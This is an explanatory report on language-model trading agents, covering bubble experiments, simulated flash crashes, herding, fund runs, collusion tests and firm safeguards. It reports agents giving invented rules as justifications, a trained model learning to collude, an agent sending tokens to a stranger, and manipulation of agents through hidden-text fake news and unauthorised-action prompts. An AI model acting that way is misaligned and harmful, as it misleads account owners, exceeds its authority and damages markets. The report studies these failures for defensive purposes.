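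Later work with newer models suggests that language models don't always trade on fundamental value. *Dissecting AI Trading*, which used nearly the same market, compared agents' notes during bubbles with their notes at other times. The notes from bubbles described chasing price rises and "riding the bubble". An agent that writes this expects others to keep paying too much, rather than assuming they are rational, and the risk is that it sells too late.

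### When the fundamental value stops working

The closest test of what a rational agent does among irrational traders comes from Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*. They recreated a laboratory market in which six participants forecast a price for 50 periods. An asset paid an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate was 5%, so its fundamental value was 3/0.05 = 60. The forecasts themselves determined the price:

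price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If all six participants forecast the fundamental value of 60, the price is 60. If five forecast 200 and the sixth, who knows the fundamental value, forecasts 60, the average forecast is about 177 and the price is about 171. If they all repeat these forecasts in the next period, the five miss by 29 and the sixth misses by 111. Each participant earned up to 1,300 points per period for an accurate forecast and nothing for an error above 7, so forecasting the fundamental value earned nothing when the others' forecasts pushed the price more than 7 away from it.

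The study tested 15 models, first in markets where all six participants were the same model. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. Five others produced bubbles, including Qwen3-14B, whose markets reached prices about 15 times the fundamental value. The remaining seven produced no bubbles but mostly made biased forecasts.

Saxena and colleagues then placed one advanced model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini first forecast prices near 60, then switched to following the trend when the price moved elsewhere. This contradicts the idea that a capable model will keep forecasting the fundamental value when others do not. It also supports the more cautious reading of Henning and colleagues' results, since Gemini had looked perfectly rational when it traded only with copies of itself.

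Gemini was more successful than GPT-5 Mini, earning an average of 535.5 points per period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents in its markets. It tried to work out how the others made their forecasts, predicted their next ones, and chose its own accordingly. GPT-5 Mini adapted more slowly, mixing the fundamental value with the trend before it gave up on the value. It earned 320.1 points, less than the 405.8 of the less sophisticated Qwen agents in its markets, even though it recognised that its first strategy had failed.

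Gemini's success is weaker evidence than it looks. The model recognised the experiment from its training data and sometimes used the price formula, which was not in the prompt, and traders in a real market have no such formula.

The Qwen agents are also imperfect substitutes for people. In the original experiment, five of the six human markets had bubbles of similar height, but they took about 16 periods to grow and only about three to lose half their peak value. Qwen's bubbles grew in about seven periods and took almost nine to fall by half. An agent that had learned to ride Qwen's bubbles might expect a slow decline and still be holding the asset when a human market crashed.

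The participants only made forecasts, so none of them could go bankrupt. An agent that forecast 60 for five periods earned little or nothing, then changed its forecast at no further cost. A short seller that waits five periods to change its position may have no money left. The experiment shows that these two models can adapt, but not that they would adapt quickly enough if they could lose money.

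### Does more reasoning help?

The evidence doesn't support a simple rule that models would do better if they thought less far ahead. In the guessing game, bigger models tended to reason further. Llama models with 1 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) guessed 53, 34 and 18 against students from various faculties, when about 24 would have won. The largest model went too far, but the smallest missed by much more.

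In *Machine Spirits*, reasoning had the opposite effect on Qwen3-14B's use of the fundamental value. The model produced bubbles with step-by-step reasoning switched on and none with it off. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a model needs some ability to project an accelerating price rise, but that a still more capable model works out the fundamental value instead. More reasoning can therefore make an agent more speculative or more rational, depending on the model.

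In a card-game test, long reasoning wasn't necessary for playing well against others. In *Cattle Trade*, Müller and Müller (2026) had seven models and three simple programs compete in a four-player game of auctions, hidden offers and bluffs. Players collect sets of animal cards over 50 to 60 turns and can try to win a card with a hidden offer worth nothing.

The two best models were Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote about 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per decision, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which wrote about 80. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the most and came ninth out of ten. This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. All seven ran at a low reasoning setting, and Müller and Müller did not vary how much any one model wrote.

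One of the simple programs tracked every card it had seen, estimated how much money each opponent had left, and bid just above what the opponent could afford. It ranked above six of the seven models, although it did not consider how its opponents reasoned and the models received the same public information. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, also adapted to its opponents' finances, bluffing bankrupt opponents and making large offers to those with money. In this game, at least, keeping accurate records of what opponents had done helped more than long reasoning.

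A trading agent could take the same approach by using past data to estimate how long overpricing lasts and how far prices rise, instead of reasoning about what sensible people would do. Its estimates would be rough, because past bubbles are few and differ greatly.

### From laboratory games to trading losses

None of these studies measured how much money a language-model agent makes or loses against live human traders in a bubble. The agents in Alpha Arena traded in markets full of people, but leverage, fees and the wording of the prompt could explain their losses just as well.

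Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested agents against a different kind of irrational trader. They mixed Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite with noise traders, programs that buy and sell random amounts. The agents saw an estimate of the fundamental value, which jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The larger the agents' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the fundamental value.

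But random traders are easy opponents because their purchases and sales largely cancel out, so they don't keep pushing the price in one direction as the buyers in a bubble do. Ross and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the price, not the agents' profits. When most traders in a market trade against a wrong price, their orders bring it back to the fundamental value. A single agent with $1,500 cannot move the price, so it has to wait for other traders to reach the same view.

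Over-analysis therefore causes trading losses only if the agent underestimates how far other people will push the price, takes a position it can't hold for long enough, and fails to change its mind in time. Liu and colleagues found indirect support for the first condition in models from 2024. The second is plausible because many agents use high leverage. The third is the most doubtful, because both advanced models that Saxena and colleagues tested among trend-followers did change their minds.

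A direct test would put agents into a market with people, allow short selling, and compare the agents' profits with those of simple programs that follow either the fundamental value or the trend. Much of what the test needs already exists in the market Lopez-Lira built for language-model agents, which has borrowed shares, collateral requirements and forced sales, but all its traders are models. The test would also have to show whether the agents were misjudging people or herding, which means following other traders instead of their own information.

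Until someone tests this, the most useful distinction is whether a position gives an agent time to learn. In the guessing game, the models never found out how people had answered, whereas an agent in a market sees new prices all day. An agent that declines to buy an overpriced share can watch the bubble grow, conclude that other traders don't share its view, and lose only a possible profit. An agent that shorts the share sees the same prices but loses money as they rise, and at $23 its broker may close the position before the agent has drawn any conclusion.

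## What happens when many such agents trade at once?

One small account can't move the price of a large company's shares, but thousands of accounts selling within the same few minutes can. Each sale may be sensible on its own, because an owner who reads alarming news is often safer in cash. But if many owners sell at once, the price can fall much further than the news justifies, and many of them sell near the bottom. Simulations suggest that language-model agents could cause such falls when they share models, prompts and news.

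In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents responding alike to similar prompts "could amplify volatility in stress", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* (2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee said agents could also strain liquidity, or how easily sellers can find buyers at a reasonable price, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

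### How one sale leads to the next

Suppose three groups of agents own a share that trades at $100. They bought at different times, so their stop-losses are at $98, $96 and $94. An ordinary investor who needs cash sells a large holding and pushes the price down to $98. The first group now sells. Buyers want only so many shares at $98, so the group has to accept lower offers, and the price drops to $96. That triggers the second group, whose sales trigger the third, and the price ends at $92 even though nothing about the company has changed.

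The fall stops when people who consider the share cheap buy it as fast as the agents sell. They may hesitate, because a rapid fall often means that someone has bad news. While they wait, each sale lowers the price further.

Xia and colleagues list stop-loss orders triggering simultaneously and rapid exits from popular positions as plausible causes of a flash crash, in which prices collapse and recover within minutes. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, there were too few buyers for a large automated sale of stock-index futures, and US share prices fell by about 9%, erasing nearly $1 trillion of market value, before recovering most of the loss within the hour.

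A language-model agent can join a sell-off even without a stop-loss order if it reads that the price is falling and its position is losing money, and decides to sell. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, which analyses the problem with a game-theoretic model, concludes that AI makes crises faster and more severe. Its reasons include the programs' speed, their reliance on the same data, and each trader's greater incentive to sell when others are selling.

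### Why the agents' mistakes may not cancel out

If agents made unrelated mistakes, a large crowd of them would be harmless, because some would buy too much while others sold too much. Ross and colleagues use a standard formula to show what happens when the mistakes are related. Take the part of each agent's order that the gap between price and fundamental value does not explain. If this part has variance σ² for one agent and an average correlation of ρ between agents, then for N agents:

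variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Averaging over more agents shrinks the independent part of their errors towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. To estimate the shared part, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. The variance for one model was 0.021, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were averaged. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between the models' errors. The average of 100 such agents would therefore have a typical error about 69% as large as a single agent's, compared with 10% if their errors were unrelated.

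Pairs of more capable models were more alike, while sharing a vendor made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues infer that using more vendors would not address the main cause of the similarity. But the 21 pairs all came from the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent pairs would, and a real effect of the vendor could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

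Acting alike helps when the shared information is right. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, the agents shared an accurate estimate of the fundamental value and kept the price close to it. In another test, they also read eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When every trader was a language model, the price was on average five to seven times further from the fundamental value than in a market of random traders. But the comments also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured how readily the agents follow instructions.

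### One false headline and 400 agents

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) presents the most detailed simulation of a crash. Wang and Saxena ran the simulation as part of FARSIGHT, their framework for rating how well trading agents withstand market stress and manipulation. They first measured how three inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, would trade a position of 300 shares. Each model saw 108 market situations three times. Half of the situations included an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

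DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Without the report, the models differed. Luna never traded, while DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents with these habits into a simulated market for one stock with a constant fundamental value of $100 per share. Each agent owned 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, about the time a popular open-source trading agent took to decide in their tests. The agents' decisions were spread over the four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100, at a rate of 80 shares per second for each dollar below it.

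With no agents in the market, the false headline barely affected the price. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs, and with 200 agents, it did so in 92% of runs. With 400 agents of any of the three models, the price crashed in every run, falling by an average of about 9.6% at its lowest point.

The speed at which the agents sell explains much of this result. A program that sells 120,000 shares evenly over ten minutes sells 200 per second. The other traders buy that many once the price is $2.50 below value, and in the simulation such a program lowered the price by 2.6%. The 400 agents also own 120,000 shares, but they can sell them all within four minutes, or about 500 per second. The price must then fall by about $6 before purchases match sales, and orders that happen to arrive together push it lower.

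DeepSeek and Gemini agents also made an existing crash worse. Without agents, a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as in 2010. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price fell by 17.3%. Those agents sold two-thirds of their owners' shares at least 5% below value, which left the owners 6.9% worse off than if they had held on. The price fell by 10.8% with Gemini agents and by 9.2% with Luna agents, which did not react to prices alone. Whether falling prices lead to further sales therefore depends heavily on the model, although all three models reacted to the headline.

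### Would more variety help?

Mixing the models reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. When Wang and Saxena used equal numbers of the three models, 400 agents still crashed the market in every run with the false headline. In the crash that began outside the agents, the market fell 12.8% instead of 17.3% because a third of the agents behaved like Luna. Using models from different vendors therefore helps only if the models behave differently.

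Varying the prompts had mixed effects. When the agents played five kinds of investor, from a cautious retiree to a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in only 4% of headline runs, but 400 still crashed it every time. Luna agents, which had not reacted to price changes before, now made the outside crash worse because some of them were told to follow trends.

Spreading the agents' decisions out over time helped most. When each agent decided on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in 13% of runs, though 600 agents still did so in 97%. Faster decisions made the agents more dangerous. When the DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, they deepened the outside crash to 35.9%.

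The simulated share was thinly traded, and crashing a deeper market takes more agents. It took about 1,500 in a market five times as deep. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents by September 2026, but to cause a similar crash, about 1,500 of them would have to own the same share in similar amounts and act on the same model's decisions.

### Which safeguards worked?

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards that work outside the model. The first freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The second limits the size of each position and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%, but does not sell its shares. The third lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. They also simulated the pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks. The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek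 agents.

| | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Order freeze only | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Position and loss limits only | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Second news source only | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Order freeze, limits and second source | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

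The order freeze was the best single safeguard because it acts on the price, whatever caused the fall, but ordinary trading sometimes sets it off. In a calm hour, it halted DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. Checking for a second source worked perfectly against the headline, but only because the simulated headline had no second source. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

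The exchange pause never started in 300 runs with the false headline. The pause rule compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes. Because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, the average fell along with the price, and the gap between them stayed too small to trigger a pause. This matters for central bankers' proposals for market-wide halts.

An ordinary stop-loss can protect a single account, but it made the simulated market much less stable when every agent had one. With stop-losses that sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past the 3% threshold, and their sales triggered more. Owners with different purchase prices and thresholds would probably not sell so close together, but their stop-losses would still worsen a fall because each sale pushes the price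 toward other owners' thresholds.

Stopping an agent while it still holds shares protects the market but leaves the owner exposed if the company really is in trouble. Wang and Saxena also tested a case in which the share's true value fell by 8%. Agents without safeguards pushed the price another 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, so their owners did worse than if they had held the shares. That result depends on the price recovering quickly. If the shares were bought with borrowed money, the broker may sell them whatever the agent's software does.

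### Do the models copy one another?

The Federal Reserve study *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) found the opposite of what many people fear. It repeated a 2009 experiment on herding, replacing the original 32 finance professionals with 32 simulated traders for each of four older models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

In the first version, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Each trader gets a private signal, either white (suggesting 100) or blue (suggesting 0), which is right 70% of the time. The trader also sees the price and earlier trades, and decides what to do for each colour. The price already reflects what those trades reveal, so it is always best to buy on white and sell on blue.

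In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to the asset. Otherwise it is worth 50 and all trades are random. A hint shows a trader that something has happened, but the program that sets the price doesn't have this information, so it reacts too weakly to the trades. Traders can then profit by ignoring their own hints and following the crowd.

| | Followed own hint | Followed the crowd |
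|---|---|---|
| Professionals, first version | 45.7% | 4.9% |
| Models, first version | 61.0% | 0% |
| Professionals, second version | 50.9% | 6.2% |
| Models, second version | 97.4% | 0% |
| Models told how to maximise profit, second version | 18.7% | 47.4% |

The models never herded without special instructions, but the professionals seldom did either, so the difference is only about five or six percentage points. In the second version, the models also missed a chance to profit from herding in about 37% of decisions. For example, after four purchases and one sale had raised the price to about 62, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that a blue signal made the asset worth 30, and chose to sell. It ignored the information in the other traders' purchases. Given that information, the asset was worth 83 on average even with a blue signal, so buying was better.

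Hansen and Lee then told the models how to make the most profitable decision, and the models herded in 47% of cases. Their average expected profit rose from 3.80 to 14.95 units per decision. Herding also became profitable more often, in 82% of decisions, probably because the agents' copying produced longer runs of trades in one direction. A firm that wants to make money has a strong reason to give its agents the same instructions, so the reassuring result may not hold in practice.

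The models also herded somewhat in a second condition, where red stood for good news and green for bad. They followed their own hint only 51% of the time and the crowd about 9% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they traded against the meaning of both signals. Their good performance with neutral colours therefore did not come from a general rule they could apply to any label.

The study is consistent with the simulated crash, where the agents reacted alike to the same headline rather than copying one another. Hansen and Lee gave their traders separate hints, so traders who acted on their own information made varied trades. If a thousand agents get their information from the same news service, each can ignore the others and still sell at the same moment. Agents may also copy opinions presented to them as information. Ren and colleagues describe a test in which models repeated the analyst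 ratings in their prompts.

### Withdrawing money from a fund

Investors can start a run by withdrawing from a fund as well as by selling shares. The fund then has to sell its assets at a loss, which leaves less for the investors who stay. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared AI investors in this situation. Some used DeepSeek R1, a language model that reasons step by step. Others used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries each action many times and keeps a running estimate of its reward.

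The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can withdraw early and receive 1 unit each. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives:

2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

Here θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the economy, and the 1.25 means the fund must sell 1.25 units of assets to pay out 1. Suppose θ is 0.6. If nobody withdraws, staying pays 1.20, so staying is better. If the other 29 withdraw, staying pays only about 0.79, so leaving is better. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are therefore both stable outcomes, and an investor's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. This holds for θ from 0.5 to just over 0.75. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

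The Q-learners and the language-model investors both behaved correctly at extreme values of θ. In the middle range, the Q-learners acted together, all leaving below a certain value of θ and all staying above it. The language-model investors split, although they were copies of one model with identical prompts and almost no randomness in their answers. Some predicted that the others would leave, and some predicted that they would stay.

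The ranking of language models and Q-learners changed when the fund could fail. In this version, the fund's investments pay double with probability θ and otherwise pay nothing, so the average payment is the same as before. The language models behaved much as before, but the Q-learners withdrew far too often, even when the economy was strong. After a few total losses, a Q-learner gives staying a low value and rarely tries it again, so it doesn't discover that staying usually pays. Researchers call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too.

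Language models therefore look safer than Q-learners in this experiment, but less predictable. The unpredictability largely disappeared when each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of its exact value. The language models then formed similar expectations and used about the same threshold to decide whether to leave. Similar thresholds make investors easier for a regulator to predict, but also more likely to leave together.

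The investors decided only once and never saw anyone else withdraw, so the experiment can't show how some withdrawals might prompt others and speed up a run. It also used a single language model. Other models may form different expectations, or may all form the same one.

### Is it a cartel if nobody punishes cheating?

Agents that react to one another could also compete less, at the expense of everyone else in the market. Economists call this tacit collusion when it happens without any agreement. In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee named collusion among the risks of trading agents (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

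In a financial market, collusion can mean that traders with the same private information place smaller orders than they would if they were competing. The price then moves less against them, and they share a larger profit. But each trader could earn more by secretly placing larger orders, so the arrangement lasts only if the others punish cheating. High profits alone don't prove that the traders would punish it.

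Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether agents punish a rival for cheating. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. Both used the same random numbers as far as possible, so the cheating was the main difference between them. For example, two sellers in a pricing game might both charge 1.81. If one suddenly charges 1.63, a rival that enforces a cartel cuts its own price, while a rival with a fixed habit stays at 1.81.

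The models rarely punished rivals unless instructed to. In the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 out of nine models did so, and only two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like prices. In the trading market, GPT-5.5 traded at close to the competitive level and did not respond measurably to a cheating rival. Qwen3-8B hardly adjusted its orders to the conditions, so it looked like a cartel member when there was a lot of other trading and like a reckless competitor when there was little. Models instructed to punish did respond, so the test could detect punishment.

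Customers pay too much either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. If agents enforce a cartel, a regulator has to remove the threat of punishment that sustains it. If prices are high because the agents misread the market, correcting the prompt or the model may be enough, and calling them a cartel would be wrong.

Further training could change how these agents behave. In the pricing game, Tran and Yu trained a small model against a rival that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to match the cuts. Copies of it then kept prices high and punished large cuts in four of nine training runs, although nobody had told the model to collude. Developers who train agents on trading profits should therefore retest them afterwards.

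### What a simulated market leaves out

The number of agents that own the same asset and act on the same information matters most, but the crash simulations assume this number. Wang and Saxena showed that 400 agents are enough to cause a crash in their simulated market. They could not show how close any real market is to that number. To find out, regulators would need to know which accounts use which models, and brokers don't necessarily know this.

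The other traders in these markets are also much simpler than real ones. In Wang and Saxena's market, they know the stock is worth $100 a share and always buy when it costs less. Real buyers might disappear after an accounting scandal, which would make the crash deeper. Or they might learn that agents overreact to headlines and buy as soon as the agents sell, which would make the crash shallower. The simulation has only one stock and no borrowing, so it leaves out forced sales and losses that spread from one market to another.

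The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The project, described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), will compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make the decisions more similar or less similar. A project poster lists a working prototype and a report as the planned results. At its last update, on June 4, 2026, the project was still under way and BIS had posted no findings.

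Even a better simulation would not replace data on real trades. Economists have a measure of herding that compares how often a group of investors is on the same side of a stock with how often this would happen by chance. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied this or any similar measure to language-model agents in live markets.

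## What limits do firms put on trading agents, and do they work?

A firm can control a trading agent by setting its instructions, restricting the information it receives and the orders it can send, requiring a person to approve those orders, and keeping records for later review. The evidence is strongest for hard limits on orders, because they work regardless of the model's reasoning. Instructions can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, but not reliably enough to protect an account on their own. There is almost no evidence on how well people catch an agent's bad orders.

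| Safeguard | Failures it targets | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Misread rules, too much or too little trading | Weeks of testing, and side effects from small changes in wording |
| Checks on inputs | False news, old figures, wrong account records | Delay, extra model calls, and the loss of true news that only one source has |
| Hard limits on orders | Oversized positions, repeated orders, unwanted withdrawals | Lower returns when the agent is right |
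| Human approval | Orders that the owner would not want | The reviewer's time, and orders that arrive late |
| Records for later review | Mistakes that nobody noticed at the time | Storage and staff, and the money is already gone |

### Rewriting the prompt 24 times

The most detailed evidence on instructions comes from the trial in which 3,505 user-funded accounts traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built the harness. Over 21 days the harness called the model 7.5 million times, and the agents made about 300,000 transactions on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The trades were worth about $20 million, and a 2.3% fee on each would have cost users about $460,000. Users could set five sliders, such as how often to trade, and write a strategy in their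 own words, but they could not pick the trades.

Before the launch, the team revised the prompt 24 times in about three weeks. It tested the versions on 3,000 replayed market situations and on groups of about 2,000 agents, and found five recurring failures.

| Failure | Change to the prompt | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents justified sales with invented rules, such as "Rule A" | Ban invented rules, and present past decisions as context | 57% of sales | 3% of sales |
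| Agents declined to trade because of the fee | Mention the fee next to the coins' usual daily moves of 10–50% | 32.5% of decisions to wait | Under 10% |
| Agents sold a falling coin whose holders were due compensation | Explain the payout before the price fall | 42.9% of funds invested | 78.0% |
| Agents read rough percentages as targets, so those on the highest activity setting traded less than those on the middle one | Replace the percentages with comparisons | Settings in the wrong order | Settings in the right order |
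| Agents treated the time since their last trade as a signal | Ban fixed rhythms and filter repeated notes | No figure | Fewer cases in samples |

The first failure resembles what happened in other experiments, where agents stuck to old plans. The agents read their earlier decisions in the prompt and treated them as rules, so the final prompt included a note that past decisions "show what you DID, not what you SHOULD do".

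The position of a sentence mattered as much as its content. With the same model and market, the agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning when the sentence about the 2.3% fee was in the eighth paragraph, and in 74% when the team moved it to the first. A designer can therefore change how an agent trades without changing any rule, and may not notice.

These figures show that the agents behaved more as their designers intended, not that users made more money. An agent that buys a coin and later sells it pays the fee twice, so the price must rise about 4.8% for it to break even. The agents showed no skill at predicting prices, so many of those that refused to trade because of the fee were probably right. Investing 78% of the funds instead of 43% is an improvement only if the users wanted that much of their money in joke cryptocurrencies.

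The before-and-after figures also come from the developers' own pre-launch tests, and some rely on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to label the agents' reasoning. The live trial used one prompt throughout, so it can't show how each change affected trading with real money. The sliders did keep working in the live trial, where agents on the lowest activity setting traded in 2.8% of cycles and those on the highest in 16.8%.

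Precise instructions from users may help too. Users who specified exit conditions or changes to settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. But users were not randomly assigned to these groups, and people who write precise instructions may also make better choices in other ways.

### Warnings that work even when they are false

A harness can also notify the model when a limit has reduced or blocked one of its orders, in the hope that the model will propose safer ones. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* tested this in TradeArena, a simulated trading environment that enforces limits outside the model. Five models made 52 weekly decisions on past prices of the S&P 500 index, bitcoin and ether. They received true reports about the limits in one condition, invented reports in the same format in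 another, and no reports in a third.

The table shows each model's return and the total size of its proposed positions near the end of the year, before any limit applied. Both are percentages of the account.

| Model | Return: true reports | Return: invented reports | Return: no reports | Planned positions: true reports | Planned positions: invented reports | Planned positions: no reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
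| GPT-5.5 | −23.2 | −30.6 | −31.2 | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | −20.9 | −24.6 | 61 | 89 | 101 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −12.5 | −27.4 | −30.6 | 107 | 102 | 102 |
| GLM-5 | −30.6 | −30.5 | −29.4 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −16.9 | −27.4 | −26.6 | 99 | 109 | 117 |

The study calls the invented reports a placebo, but they were not harmless, because they gave the model false data about its own trading. It concludes that such reports can make a model sound aware of risk, and sometimes plan smaller positions, without improving its decisions. The figures support this only in part. Compared with no reports, the invented ones reduced the planned positions of three models and left those of the other two unchanged. They changed returns by less than four percentage points in either direction.

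GPT-5.5, Kimi and Claude had better returns with true reports, but Gemini and GLM-5 did not. Luck may explain much of this. Gemini lost 30.8% in one run with true reports and 19.9% in another, a gap larger than most of the differences between conditions.

A harsher version of the test gave three of the models false reports of repeated violations and heavy trading costs. All three planned smaller positions than they had with true reports, although GPT-5.5's were only slightly smaller. GPT-5.5 and Claude then lost about nine percentage points more, while Gemini did slightly better.

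A model that becomes more cautious after a warning in its prompt may not have checked whether the warning is true. Designers who test a written safeguard should therefore also test a false version. Otherwise they could mistake careful language for better judgement. They also have to protect the channel that carries the warnings, since anyone who can write to it can influence the trades.

The experiment also suggests that accurate reports about the limits can't replace the limits themselves. In the first 13 weeks, the limits took effect every week. In the last 13 weeks, after most of a year of accurate feedback, they still took effect in 10 weeks for four of the models and in nine for Gemini.

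### Checking what the agent reads

False information can reach an agent through a news service that is working normally. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment that used hidden text and look-alike letters to alter one day's headlines. This lowered annual returns by 3.7 percentage points on average and by 17.7 in the worst case. In another experiment, 69% of fake news items reached the agent's decision and 27% changed the trade.

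One defence is to have several models gather information separately and keep what they agree on. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, built a system that does this for company accounts, market data, news and public opinion. In its most exact version, a program splits each model's report into single claims and groups claims that have similar meanings and similar numbers. Each group then gets a score:

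score = α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion

Support is the share of reports that contain the claim, cohesion is the average similarity of the claims in the group, and α, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weights. Suppose three of four models report that a company's sales grew 12%, and the fourth reports 20%. The 12% claim has support of 0.75 and cohesion close to 1, so with equal weights it scores about 0.88. The 20% claim has support of 0.25, and the system gives it less weight in the trading decision.

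In a test on Apple, Google and NVIDIA shares in the first quarter of 2024, this filter raised the average return from about 10% to about 26% and the largest drawdown from about 3% to about 8%. Investing more of the agent's money in a rising market would also raise both, so the result doesn't show that the agent made better choices. Adding a memory of how past trades had turned out then lowered the drawdown and slightly reduced returns.

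The models' training data may also cover the test period. One of the two models in the system was Grok 4, which came out in 2025 and was probably trained on text about early 2024. Web searches can also return articles from after the trading date. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues therefore ran another test from January 1 to February 18, 2026, in which the system decided at 1 p.m. each trading day using only information available by then. It earned more than the single models, with less risk. But seven weeks is a very short record, and the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio over that time is about 2.7. The test again covered only three stocks and left out trading costs.

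A more basic weakness is that the models can agree because they share a source. Four models given the same false article will repeat the same false claim, and the system will give it a high score. The filter is better suited to errors that one model makes alone, such as an invented sales figure. To catch a false headline, the harness has to check whether the models' reports come from different sources.

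Any such filter can also discard true reports, because important news often appears in one place first. Li, Gonsalves and colleagues acknowledge that their method can suppress a correct report that only a minority of the models found, especially when conditions change quickly.

### Limits the model cannot override

Ren and colleagues describe a small experiment that compared rules in an agent's prompt with rules enforced by separate software. It included 36 attempts to make a financial agent carry out an unauthorised action. An agent without rules accepted all 36, and an agent with rules in its prompt accepted 20. In a third design, the model could only propose an action, and ordinary software checked who had requested it, whether the rules allowed it, and whether the necessary people had approved it. That design accepted none of the 36 and still passed all eight legitimate requests. The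 designers chose the test cases themselves, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how well it would stop new attacks.

The blockchain trial used hard limits of this kind. The software rejected any order that exceeded the owner's maximum trade size or the account's balance, or that involved a coin outside the permitted 12. The agent could trade but could not withdraw money or change its own settings. A similar block on withdrawals would have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending its tokens to a stranger, even if it had the wrong figure for its balance.

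Barton and colleagues report that 99.9% of the valid transactions went through, a figure that excludes orders the software had rejected. It shows that the system could carry out permitted trades, but not whether those trades were sensible.

A hard limit restricts only the quantity it applies to. In the earlier example, an agent with $10,000 keeps buying $2,000 worth of the same share because its faulty record shows that it owns none. A limit of 25% of the account on each order would allow every purchase, but the same limit on the total position would stop the second one, as long as the software takes the position from the broker and not from the agent's record.

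In one TradeArena test with 51 US stocks, GPT-5.5 proposed positions worth 160% of its account in Alphabet's two types of share, whose prices moved almost identically. The limits cut this to less than 10%. But the main limit, 8% per stock, applied to each type separately, even though both were stakes in the same company. A firm that wants to prevent concentration also needs a limit on groups of assets that tend to rise and fall together.

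Hard limits restrict good trades as well as bad ones. The table compares results in TradeArena with and without limits, in percent. The study's results do not name the two language models in the table.

| Trader and period | Return with limits | Return without limits | Largest drawdown with limits | Largest drawdown without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, simulated prices | 42.3 | 46.8 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
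| Rule-based program, 2021–2026 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 36.6 | 51.0 |
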